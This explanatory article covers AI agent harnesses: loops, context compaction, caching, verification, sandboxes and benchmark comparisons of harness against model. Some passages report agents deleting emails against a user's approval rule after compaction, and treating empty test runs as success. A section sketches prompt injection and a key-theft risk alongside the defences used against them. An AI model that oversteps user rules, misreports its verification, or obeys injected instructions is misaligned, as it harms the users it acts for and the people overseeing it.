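# Agent harnesses and scaffolding: what they add to AI models and how far they depend on know-how inside the labs

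## What are agent harnesses and scaffolding?

An agent harness is the software around an AI language model that turns the model's text into action. It assembles the model's input, runs the commands the model requests, returns the results, and determines when to retry or stop. "Scaffold" means the same thing. Two well-known examples are Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. A programmer types a request such as "fix this bug", and the software reads files, changes them and runs tests, sometimes for hours without supervision.

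Harnesses get far less attention than the models inside them. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who study what drives AI progress, argue that the choice of harness sometimes matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

### The model and the loop

A language model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. Software converts the input into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The model then produces more tokens, one at a time, and software converts them back into text. By itself, the model cannot open a file or visit a web page. It also retains nothing between calls, so the text of each call must contain whatever the model needs.

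The context window limits the length of that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) defines it as the maximum number of tokens for one call, including both input and output. A small window can rule a model out for agent work. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which describes an early agent for repairing software, found Llama 3's 8,000-token window too small. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model with a 128,000-token window, had room for several turns of work.

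A model acts on the world through tool calls. The harness sends the model text that lists the available tools and the details each one needs. The model can then reply with a structured request, in effect "run this command in this folder", instead of an answer. The request is only text, so the harness has to read it and run the command.

Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes how Codex links these calls. The harness sends the model standing instructions, the list of tools, a note on the current folder and the agent's permissions, and finally the user's request. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the text and calls the model again with the full text. This repeats until the model replies with a message for the user and no tool call. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so a harness also needs a way to shorten the text before it fills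 the context window, such as replacing old parts with a summary (compaction).

A model that works towards a goal in such a loop is an agent. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto says an agent must at least be able to read files, run programs and fetch things from the web.

### One bug fix, turn by turn

Yang and colleagues print the complete record of one small repair. The agent consisted of GPT-4 Turbo and their own harness, SWE-agent. The bug was in Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. A user had reported that the library mishandled the word GET when it was passed as raw bytes, which Python writes as `b'GET'`. The library kept the b and the quotation marks as part of the word, so the server answered "404 Not Found". The user also identified the file and the faulty line of code.

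The harness first sent the model a description of its commands, a worked example of a different repair, the complaint, and a list of tips. The model replied with a sentence or two of reasoning and one command, a search for a file named `sessions.py`. The harness ran the search and returned two locations.

On the second turn the model requested the copy in the source folder, writing that the other was probably a by-product of building the library. The harness showed the first 100 of the file's 671 lines, which did not include the bug, and a count of the lines below.

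The model then requested a search of the file for the function in the complaint, and the harness found it on lines 16 and 428. On the fourth turn, the model requested line 428, and the harness moved its 100-line view there.

On the fifth turn, the model wrote an edit replacing that line with four lines that first convert bytes to ordinary text. The harness checked the new code for syntax errors, saved it, and displayed the changed file with a reminder to check the indentation. If the harness had found a serious error, it would have discarded the edit and asked for another.

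The model used five more commands to create a short test script, fill it in, run it, delete it and submit the change. When the script ran, the server answered normally. The repair later passed the tests that Yang and colleagues used for grading.

The model decided where to look and what to write, while the harness controlled how much each look revealed and which edits could go through. One of the tips was to reproduce the bug before fixing it, but the harness did not enforce this. The model wrote its test script only after the edit, so the run never showed the bug occurring. The human programmers' fix used a helper function already in the library. That function's name was displayed at the second turn, among the opening lines of the file, but the model wrote its own version.

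### What the word covers

Definitions vary. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, starts from the broadest one, in which the harness is everything in an agent except the model, but considers it too broad to use without narrowing. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide everything outside the model into six functions: presenting observations to the model, managing the context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and checking or restraining what the agent does. Chua (2026), who works at OpenAI, defines the harness more narrowly in *How I think about Codex*, as the collection of instructions and tools. Gundlach and colleagues use a broader definition than Chua's, which includes procedures such as running a task several times and taking a majority vote.

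Disagreements over how much a harness adds can come from different definitions. If ten attempts and a vote do better than one attempt, people may attribute the gain to the harness or just to the extra computing, depending on which definition they use.

A harness can also be tiny. The core of mini-swe-agent, described in *The minimal AI software engineering agent*, is about 100 lines of Python. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it solves 74% of a standard set of software repairs.

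Three groups build harnesses, often on top of one another's work. The company that sells the agent builds the product itself, which consists of the loop, the tools and the standing instructions. Most people mean this layer when they say "Claude Code" or "Codex".

Users then add another layer, which Böckeler calls the outer harness. It is mostly instruction files, often named AGENTS.md, and tests and other automatic checks that alert the agent to its mistakes. In Hashimoto (2026), *My AI Adoption Journey*, each line of the instruction file for the program Ghostty addresses a past mistake by an agent. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a much larger case at OpenAI, where a team that began with three engineers built a product of about a million lines of code in five months without writing any of it by hand. They first tried one big instruction file, but it left the agent less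 room for the task and soon went out of date, so they replaced it with about 100 lines that point to other documents. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing such results, and that there is no account of how the team verified that the product does what it should.

Evaluators, who test models and publish scores, need a harness too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness from the evaluation harness, which assigns tasks, records each run and grades it. Both affect the score. In one published test set, some tasks required a script but didn't specify where to save it, and the grader checked only one location, so an agent could write a correct script and still fail. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compare models on equal terms by running each one in the same minimal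 loop with a command line as its only tool.

### How to read the scores

A pass rate is the share of test tasks that an agent solves. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo solved 54 of 300 tasks (18%) in SWE-agent and 11% with only a plain command line. Subtracting one rate from the other gives a difference of 7 percentage points, although 18% is 64% more than 11%. A 95% confidence interval is a range around a measured rate, calculated so that if the experiment were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate. For 54 of 300, the interval runs from roughly 14% to 23%.

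The measured gain also depends on which agents are compared. Yang and colleagues report a headline gain of 10.7 points, but that figure comes from comparing SWE-agent, which had a worked example in its prompt, with a command-line agent that had none. When both had an example, the gap was 7 points.

Results also change from run to run. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate on a task will pass it three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

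### From ReAct to Claude Code

The loop first appeared as a way of writing prompts. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (October 2022) showed PaLM, a Google model, a few worked examples that cycled through a written thought, an action and the action's result. They did not change the model's weights. To answer factual questions, the model could take three actions: search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer.

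ReAct scored 60.9% on a test of checking claims, against 56.3% for reasoning without any actions. On questions that require combining several Wikipedia pages, it scored slightly lower, 27.4% against 29.4%. Yao and colleagues read samples of wrong answers and found that invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures of pure reasoning and none of ReAct's. ReAct sometimes failed because the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and in 23% of its failures the search had returned nothing useful.

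In spring 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI ran models in a loop with no person involved. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) attributes their poor reliability to errors compounding across steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a twenty-step task succeeds about 36% of the time. This calculation assumes that nothing catches errors, and much of later harness design, including SWE-agent's syntax check, tries to catch them.

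The code editors of 2023 and 2024, such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, returned control to the programmer, who directed the work while the model made suggestions. Devin, an agent that was again fully autonomous, succeeded on only about 15% of tasks in a trial by the research group Answer.AI.

SWE-agent, published in May 2024, provided early measurements of how much the interface alone can improve a model's performance. Yang and colleagues argued that models need tools designed for them, much as programmers need a good editor, and tested this on 2,294 real bugs. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of them when it was given some relevant files and wrote a fix in one go, and 12.5% when it worked in SWE-agent. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus went from 3.8% to 10.5%. The harness therefore helped models from two companies, but Claude 3 Opus scored higher without it and GPT-4 Turbo scored higher with it, perhaps because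 Yang and colleagues had designed it around GPT-4 Turbo.

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. It ran in a terminal, let the model execute commands and change files directly, and replaced human approval of every edit with rules about what the agent may do. McAteer says annualized sales reached about $1 billion within six months. He attributes the product's success to timing, saying that its makers designed it for the next model rather than the current one and that models had just become reliable enough to be left alone. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact, and commercial success is weak evidence for it.

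The word "harness" spread a year later. OpenAI's engineers were already using it for the core of Codex in January 2026. On February 5 Hashimoto used "harness engineering" to mean the habit of changing an agent's surroundings after each mistake so that the mistake cannot recur, but was unsure whether the practice already had a name. Six days later OpenAI published Lopopolo's article under that title. Böckeler observed that "harness" appears only once in the article's text and wondered whether the title was an afterthought. Accounts differ on who coined the phrase. Guo and colleagues credit Hashimoto and OpenAI, while the engineer Addy Osmani, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, credits Viv Trivedy.

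### Code or skill?

Outsiders can get much of the code in labs' harnesses. OpenAI publishes the Codex harness, and the code behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026. If a lab's results come partly from its harness, though, that part may still depend on skill that others cannot copy.

Anyone can paste the tips in SWE-agent's prompt into another harness, but having the text may not be enough. Yang and colleagues arrived at the tips by running the agent on practice tasks, reading the records by hand and writing advice against the mistakes they saw. A team that copies the list gets advice fitted to the failures of a 2024 model, but copying doesn't teach it to spot the next model's failures. That skill may be tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use without having written it down. But reading records and noting mistakes is hardly a secret method, and a competent team might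 learn it in weeks.

Some of the advantage may come from fitting the model and the harness to each other. According to Chua, OpenAI trains its Codex models with the harness present and shapes the harness around the models. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that this joint tuning gives a lab an edge that outsiders cannot easily reproduce, since they cannot retrain the model, but acknowledge that their data do not show it. Lukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the design behind today's language models, said in June 2026 that it was hard to pin down what had made agents markedly better around the previous Christmas, because the harness, the later stages of training and the underlying models had all changed around that time.

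## How does a harness turn a model into a working agent?

SWE-agent repaired the Requests bug in ten commands. Many agents now run for hours, which creates problems that don't arise in such a short repair. The text outgrows the context window, costs rise, small errors pile up, and sometimes a machine crashes mid-run. Most parts of a harness exist because someone ran into one of these problems.

### Context

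Bolin explains that each item in the text Codex sends to the model has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority), which indicates how much weight the model should give it. Codex uses standing instructions written for the specific model. It then collects the user's instruction files from several places and generally puts the more specific ones later.

A harness can also look things up before the model starts. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, added a step to its coding agent that lists the surrounding folders and finds installed programs such as Python. According to *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026), it did this because agents make many mistakes when they have to search for these things themselves.

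Models get worse at finding and using the relevant parts of the history as it grows, a problem developers call context rot. One remedy is to load instructions in stages. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), by Prabaker and Wilson of Anthropic, describes how the company does this with "skills", each a package of instructions for one kind of job. The harness first shows the model a short description of each skill and loads the full text only when the job requires it.

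### Tools

Tool definitions take up context too, and each extra tool is another option that the model can choose wrongly. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in several harnesses and read the logs. One harness offered every tool, with long descriptions and raw error messages. The models made fewer malformed requests and repeated less of their exploration in another harness, which offered only the relevant tools, with short descriptions and errors in a fixed format. That harness also shortened the history, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the tools alone. Zhang and colleagues also cite the software company Vercel, which cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and found that the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

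Tools can also return too much information. SWE-agent dealt with this by showing 100 lines of a file at a time. A newer method, which Prabaker and Wilson call programmatic tool calling, lets the model write a short program that makes a series of tool calls and returns only the final result. A model looking for the three largest of 200 files then reads three names instead of 200 records. But a mistake in the program can discard something important before the model sees it. The format a model must use for its edits also affects how well it performs, and the best format varies by model.

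### Compaction and trimming

Compaction replaces old turns with a summary, usually written by a model. Trimming uses a fixed rule to delete old material, typically the output of early tool calls, and needs no model.

Codex compacts the conversation automatically once the token count passes a threshold. In an early version, the user typed a command to start compaction, and the model wrote an ordinary summary. Codex now uses a service on OpenAI's servers that returns a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. According to Bolin, the encrypted item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Other developers can use the service, but they cannot read the encrypted item's contents.

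Compaction, or shortening the history, requires guessing what later turns will need, but for programming tasks the guess is usually good enough. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that scores barely changed when models with million-token windows had to compact their histories at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. No compaction method consistently did better than letting the model write its own summary, even when the harness also saved the full history to a file.

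But an agent can reread code from the disk, while an instruction that a user gave once may exist only in the conversation. The same study found that, in real user sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to change six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build. A benchmark that grades only the finished program would miss most of these losses.

Compaction can lead an agent to break a user's rules. In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent tidied an email inbox under a rule that it must get the user's approval before deleting anything. It broke the rule in none of the sessions before compaction and in 30% of them afterwards. In 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions, the summary had omitted the rule. Restating the rule in the user's next message cut the rate to 13%, so some agents still deleted emails without approval when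 the latest message included the rule.

Another approach is to let the model choose what to drop. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) tested this in NOOA, a harness from NVIDIA. In the standard setup, the harness had the history summarized when it reached 80% of the context limit, and kept the original instructions and the ten latest events. In the alternative, the model could replace any stretch of its history with a summary at any time and retrieve the original later. The agent had to answer 90 questions about US federal finances by searching a large collection of documents.

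With a limit of 32,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 21% of the questions correctly in the standard arrangement and 56% when it managed its own context. The gain shrank as the limit rose. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 edited its context in only 4% of tasks. When the harness warned it that space was running out, it usually gave an answer instead of editing. Unless the instructions told them to wait, two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compacted their context long before they needed to, and at limits of 128,000 tokens and above they scored about 8 points below the standard arrangement. Devoto and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Sol to manage its own context, but they do not know how any of the four models was trained.

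### Prompt caching

Resending the whole history with every call is expensive. Suppose an agent works for 50 turns and each turn adds 2,000 tokens. The first call contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 100,000. The total is 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million input tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. Doubling the number of turns would roughly quadruple the total.

Prompt caching removes most of this cost. As a model reads a text, it computes intermediate values for each token, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. The company running the model can store these values and reuse them in the next call if the new text begins in exactly the same way. *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (2026), an independent guide, reports savings of up to 90% on input tokens. With the full 90% saving, the 2.45 million repeated tokens in the example cost as much as 245,000 new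 ones. Adding the 100,000 new tokens brings the total to the equivalent of 345,000, so the bill falls to about a seventh, ignoring any fee for writing to the cache.

Changing even one word near the start of the text can lose this saving. If that happens before the 50th call, the provider has to process all 100,000 tokens again, while with the cache the call would have cost the equivalent of 11,800 tokens. Codex had a bug of this kind when it first supported MCP, a standard for connecting outside tools to agents, because it did not always list those tools in the same order. The model could still use the tools, but the changed order caused cache misses. Codex's engineers now avoid altering earlier text where they can. If the user switches to another folder, for example, Codex adds a message about it at the end and leaves the old folder note unchanged.

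Compaction shortens the text by summarizing it, but this invalidates the cached values for everything after the edit, even passages that have not changed. Devoto and colleagues tried reusing those values as an approximation. In tests with one open-weight model, this cut the computing needed to read the input by 4–15% per request, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

### Errors and retries

Small gains in per-step reliability matter a lot over a long task. If every step must succeed, going from 95% to 99% per step raises the success rate of a 20-step task from about 36% to about 82% (0.99²⁰), and 99.9% would raise it to about 98%. A harness can raise the effective per-step rate without a better model by catching and repairing errors. It would have to repair four out of every five to get from 95% to 99%.

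Real tasks can be easier than this calculation suggests, because an agent whose search finds nothing can search again. They can also be harder, because one mistaken belief early on may cause errors in many later steps.

Some errors, such as a timed-out request or a dropped connection, can go away by themselves. When one occurs, one harness that Zhang and colleagues built tries again up to three times, waiting longer after each failure. If the error persists, the harness passes it to the model as an observation so that the model can try something else. A more elaborate version also saves checkpoints and can return to an earlier one when it detects a problem.

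Retrying doesn't help when the plan is bad. Trivedy describes "doom loops", in which an agent makes small variations on the same broken solution, more than ten times in some records. LangChain's harness counts the edits to each file and, after a certain number, adds a note for the model to read, suggesting that it reconsider its approach. Trivedy acknowledges that the model may carry on regardless.

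### Verification

In LangChain's records, agents most often failed by writing a solution, rereading the code, deciding it looked fine and stopping. LangChain changed the instructions to require a plan, tests and a comparison of the results with the original request. It also made the harness interrupt the agent the first time it tries to finish and remind it to verify its work against the task.

Running tests doesn't show that a repair works if the agent misreads the results. In the logs that Zhang and colleagues studied, agents in the less careful harnesses sometimes submitted a repair that fixed the reported bug but broke something else, or treated a test command that ran no tests as evidence of success. In a long project at Anthropic, Claude began to break existing features almost every time it added a new one. The engineer in charge responded with continuous integration, which automatically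 tests each change, and stricter rules against changes that break working code.

Some harnesses use a separate agent to judge qualities that ordinary tests cannot capture. Anthropic described one such harness in March 2026. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator opens the program in a browser and uses it as a customer would. Before each stage of work, the generator and the evaluator agree on what would count as finished. They agreed on 27 criteria for one part of a program for making video games.

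The engineer who built this harness compared it with a single agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 and the same request for a game maker in both cases. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The harness with the evaluator produced games that worked, though with some rough edges, and cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison shows that an evaluator can catch this kind of failure, but a single request can't show how often it will.

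The evaluator needed a lot of work. In early runs it found real bugs but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the program. The engineer read its logs for judgements that a person would have made differently, and revised its instructions over several rounds. It still missed bugs in parts of the program that it had not explored. Prabaker and Wilson report that in a later experiment the evaluator laid down a melody and drum tracks in a music program. People who listened thought the music was poor, which the evaluator could not detect because it had no way to hear it.

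### Subagents

A subagent keeps the clutter of a side task out of the main agent's context. It can read dozens of files in its own context window and return a paragraph. According to figures from the company Morph, cited by Zhang and colleagues, adding a search subagent to an otherwise identical harness raised scores on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, by just over 2 points. Subagents can also save money. Prabaker and Wilson describe using an expensive model to plan and a cheaper one to carry out the plan.

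The fresh context window is also a weakness, because a new agent doesn't know what the others have learned. In the long Anthropic project, each agent started in an empty environment and spent considerable time getting oriented, so the engineer told the agents to keep project guides and progress notes up to date.

Dividing the work can also spread mistakes, because a planning agent's bad technical decision affects every agent that follows the plan. The planner in Anthropic's game-maker experiment therefore described what the product should do and left most technical details to the agent that wrote the code.

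### Work that outlasts one context window

Some projects are too long for any context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) compares the problem to a team of engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Left to themselves, agents tended to attempt too much at once and run out of context with a feature half built.

Anthropic's solution uses two kinds of session. In the first, an agent turns the user's request, such as "build a Slack clone", into a set of files, including a list of features, a progress file and a setup script that starts the program. The list gives the steps for testing each feature and initially marks every feature as failing. For example, the test for sending a message in a channel might include reloading the page to confirm that the message is still there.

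Each later session starts with an empty context. The agent reads the progress file, runs the setup script and checks that the program still works. It then picks one failing feature, builds it and tests it in a browser. If the feature works, the agent saves the code, marks the feature as passing and ends the session. In the next session, the agent can continue from the saved files alone.

Even the file format matters in a design like this. According to Prabaker and Wilson, Anthropic stored the feature list as JSON, a rigid data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary prose. They acknowledge that the method has a weakness, because the first agent could list hundreds of features and later sessions then had to carry out its mistaken design decisions.

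Starting a new session also kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up its work too early, which it tended to do when it estimated that its context window was nearly full. Compaction did not fix this problem. Anthropic dropped the restarts when a later model no longer wrapped up early.

Interruptions also come from outside the model, such as when a user closes a browser tab or a laptop goes to sleep. Chen (2026), in *Unlocking the Codex harness*, explains that Codex saves the history of each conversation so that a user can resume it later or split it into two branches. In the web version, Codex keeps this history on a server and continues working when the tab closes.

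Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, from April 2026, describes a more thorough separation. Anthropic had been running each agent inside a single container, an isolated software environment that held the harness, the record of the session and the files the agent was working on. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers also had trouble finding out why a session was stuck, because the container often held the user's data, so they could not freely look inside.

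Anthropic split this system into a session log, a harness and a sandbox. The session log is a permanent list of everything that has happened. The harness calls the model, passes on its requests and adds each new event to the log. The agent runs code and edits files in the sandbox, which the harness treats like any other tool, sending it a name and an input and getting text back. If a sandbox fails, the model receives an error message and can request a new sandbox. If the harness crashes, another copy reads the log and continues from the last event. The log also makes compaction less risky, because the harness can retrieve old events that the summary left out.

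The split also lets the agent start responding sooner. Previously, every session waited for its container to start, even if the agent never needed to run code. Now the model can begin immediately, and the harness starts a sandbox only when the model requests one. Anthropic reports that the median wait for the first token fell by roughly 60%, and that the 95th-percentile wait, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%. These figures don't measure whether the agent completes more tasks.

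### Sandboxes and permissions

An agent that can run commands can also delete files or send private data to a stranger. Even a well-designed agent may do this if it reads a web page or document containing hidden instructions that the model mistakes for the user's. This attack is called prompt injection.

Harnesses limit the damage with sandboxes and permissions. A sandbox restricts which files and websites any command from the model can reach. Permissions require a person's consent for certain actions. Chen explains that when Codex needs approval to run a command, it pauses until the user allows or denies the request. The user can also approve all future commands that begin the same way, which saves time but reduces the user's control.

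Compaction can remove rules written into the context, but not rules that the harness enforces. If the inbox harness had blocked every deletion until the user approved it, the agent could not have deleted emails without consent, no matter what the summary omitted.

But protection often has gaps. Codex's sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides. Tools that users connect through MCP run outside it and need their own safeguards. In Anthropic's old single-container design, the code Claude wrote ran alongside the access keys for outside services. An attacker who got Claude to read its own environment could have taken the keys and started new sessions with them.

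Anthropic considered giving the keys narrower permissions, but was wary of relying on a guess about what an increasingly capable model could do with a limited key. Instead, it moved the keys out of the agent's reach. When the agent needs an outside service, it sends the request to a separate program, which fetches the key from secure storage and makes the call.

### The harness as a controller

Zhang and colleagues describe this arrangement in terms of control theory, the mathematics of systems that measure their results and adjust accordingly, such as thermostats and autopilots. Let *s* be the full state of the agent at a given step, including anything in storage. The model receives only *c*(*s*), a projection of the state that the harness selects and arranges as text, and chooses an action *a* with probability π(*a* | *c*(*s*)). The action produces an observation *o*, such as the output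 of a command. The harness combines *s*, *a* and *o* into the next state, *s′*, and the cycle repeats.

This description helps explain some of the failures above. After compaction, the inbox rule was usually missing from *c*(*s*), and a model can't follow a rule that isn't in its input. A small change in a harness can also have a large effect, because each step's output becomes part of the next step's input. One missing line at step 5 may alter everything that follows.

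Zhang and colleagues then define three properties of a harness:

- **Stability.** The agent's expected distance from its goal never grows. If *V*(*s*) is that distance, then E[*V*(*s′*) | *s*] ≤ *V*(*s*) at every step.
- **Context drift.** This is how far the current context has moved from the original one. Software converts both into numerical form, and a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much they differ.
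- **Control lag.** This is the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and the correction reaching the model.

From here on, control theory is more of an analogy. A thermostat can measure its distance from the goal in degrees, but nobody has a similar measure for a half-finished software repair. A good repair may also break ten tests before it fixes them all, which could count as unstable under the definition. Drift has a similar problem, since the context ought to change as an agent moves from reading code to testing a fix. Zhang and colleagues call the three properties conceptual tools and did not estimate them in their experiment. They also designed a test of whether small disturbances, such as shuffling the retrieved passages, have the outsized effects the theory predicts, but have not run it.

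They go further and argue that an agent's response to problems is a property of the harness, which a better model does not improve. That seems too strong. Given the same error message from the same harness, one model may respond more sensibly than another. The division between model and harness is also less clear in the experiments by Devoto and colleagues, where the model itself changed *c*(*s*) by choosing what to summarize, and some models did this much better than others.

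### Testing the parts

Builders usually change several parts of a harness at once, which makes it hard to find out which ones matter. When the engineer at Anthropic made drastic cuts to the game-maker harness, its performance fell and the engineer couldn't easily tell which cut was responsible, but removing one part at a time worked better.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), one of the more careful tests of trimming, ran an open-weight model, Qwen3.6, twice on each of 169 software repairs. In the control version, the harness kept the full history and stopped when that history filled the context window. In the other version, once the window was half full, the harness left the four newest tool results intact and cut the middle out of older ones, removing more as they aged. In one run, it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512.

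With a small context window of 20,480 tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 43 tasks in the control version and 72 in the trimming version. Three other open-weight models also solved more tasks with trimming under the same settings. With a window of 262,144 tokens, which almost no run filled, Qwen3.6 solved 102 tasks in the control version and 101 with trimming.

Besides trimming, the second version responded when the model repeated itself or stopped making progress, and it guarded against a few predictable problems with commands. Lewis did not test these safeguards separately. They remained active with the large window, where the advantage disappeared, so trimming probably accounts for most of the gain on these tasks. On another benchmark, FeatureBench, agents in the second version passed more of the required tests even with the large window, though they completed no more tasks. The other safeguards may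 have helped there.

The size of the gain also depends on the comparison. With the small window, the control version often ran out of space and stopped, while the trimming version kept going and made about twice as many model calls. Most commercial harnesses would have compacted the history at that point, but Lewis did not compare trimming with compaction. The result shows that trimming is much better than stopping, at least for open-weight models with small windows.

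LangChain's experiment used a stronger model and made more changes. With the model fixed at GPT-5.2-Codex, the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8% to 66.5%, a gain of about 12 tasks. The changes included the folder listing, exit check and loop detector described above, along with warnings about the time remaining. Trivedy does not report how much each change contributed.

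One adjustment, which had little to do with tools or instructions, was to how long GPT-5.2-Codex reasons before it acts. The agent scored 53.9% when it used the highest reasoning setting throughout, because it often ran out of time, and 63.6% at the next setting down. LangChain settled on the highest setting for planning and checking and the lower one in between. A good part of the final score may therefore come from managing the benchmark's strict time limits, which, as Trivedy notes, most real programming does not have. LangChain also found the agent's mistakes by studying its attempts at this benchmark, so some of the changes may suit these 89 tasks better than others.

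*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) comes closer to isolating individual parts, though with much smaller models. For a model with 9 billion parameters, the most valuable parts were a saved ledger and a file of lessons from earlier attempts. Removing the ledger, together with the controls that relied on it, lowered the score on unseen tasks by 0.145, and removing the lessons lowered it by 0.076. The two worked only in combination, and with the ledger alone the model did no better than with no harness improvements. Removing the checks that blocked certain actions or stopped the agent from finishing too early made no clear difference on the development tasks.

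A model with 4 billion parameters, by contrast, relied most on its lessons and on three specially made tools. Removing its exit check had no effect on the tasks used during development, so a builder who tested only on those would have discarded the check. On unseen tasks, however, removing it cut the share of runs that delivered a result from 88% to 73%.

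## How much do results change when only the harness changes?

Researchers have run many comparisons that keep the model and swap the whole harness. When both harnesses are mature products, the success rate often changes by less than 5 percentage points. Some swaps have moved it by 30 points or more, usually because one harness was very basic, was built for other work, or didn't suit how the model tends to work. The cost of a task can also change several-fold, often with no matching change in success.

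### The claim that the harness matters more than the model

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the choice of harness often affects scores more than the choice of model. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis. It covers only leading models of similar ability, since a large enough gap between two models would outweigh any harness. They say an experiment on long tasks with comparable models would refute the thesis if scores varied more across models than across harnesses.

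Some of the evidence comes from a leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL, a range of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points, or about twice the range across the six models. But this comparison covers only one model in two harnesses, and the model's developer made one of them, Claude Code.

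Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing three models in three harnesses, twice each, on 100 repairs from SWE-bench Verified, the part of SWE-bench whose tasks people have checked. The minimal harness neither summarized the history nor retried failed tool calls. The improved one did both and offered fewer tools, and the full one also checked the agent's work at every step. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

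| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while the models in any one harness were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. Zhang and colleagues compare the two effects using variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A model's scores had an average variance of 18.5 across harnesses, which is 7.8 times the average variance of 2.4 across models within a harness. The ratio was large in both runs, at 8.7 and 6.8.

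### Model, harness and fit

That ratio leaves out how well a particular harness suits a particular model, which statisticians call interaction. An invented example with two models and two harnesses shows how to separate it:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 56 | 58 |
| Average | 65 | 53 | 59 |

Each score is the sum of the overall average, a model effect, a harness effect and an interaction. The two models average 60 and 58, each 1 point from the overall average of 59, so the model part of the variance is 1² = 1. The harnesses average 65 and 53, each 6 points from 59, so the harness part is 6² = 36.

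If those effects simply added up, model A in harness 1 would score 59 + 1 + 6 = 66. It scores 70, which is 4 points more. The other three scores also differ from their predicted values by 4 points, some above and some below, so the interaction part is 4² = 16. The three parts add up to 53, which is the variance of the four scores.

In this example, the harness accounts for 68% of the variance, the interaction between harness and model for 30%, and the model for 2%. Model A wins by 10 points in harness 1 but loses by 6 in harness 2, so which model is better depends on the harness.

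*MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares models and harnesses on medical tasks, points out that the ratio Zhang and colleagues use counts the interaction between model and harness twice, once in each of its two averages. In the invented example, the variance across harnesses is 100 for model A and 4 for model B. The average is 52, of which 36 comes from the harness and 16 from the interaction. The variance across models is 25 in harness 1 and 9 in harness 2. The average is 17, of which 1 comes from the model and 16 from the interaction. The ratio is therefore about 3, even though the harness part is 36 times the model part.

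Splitting the variance in the nine scores from the real experiment in the same way gives about 16.7 for the harness, 1.8 for the interaction between harness and model, and 0.6 for the model. By this measure, the harness accounts for 88% of the variance, which fits the thesis even better than the ratio of 7.8 does.

The design of the experiment favors this result, though. Zhang and colleagues picked the three models because they were almost tied on a coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, so there was little difference between models to find. The minimal harness also lacks features that most working agents have, and excluding that harness lowers the ratio from 7.8 to about 3.3. They count six reversals out of a possible nine in the ranking of two models, but three of the six depend on a half-point gap, which a single task in one of the two runs could produce. They do not claim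 that 7.8 applies universally.

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a much larger reversal. They ran stronger models on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In OpenHands, an open-source harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, a leaner harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38.

Judging from the logs, one reason may be that PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can leave the agent waiting until the task runs out of time. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most of its commands. Across two of the benchmarks, 34 runs in PI ended with a command that never finished, and the model received no sign that anything was wrong.

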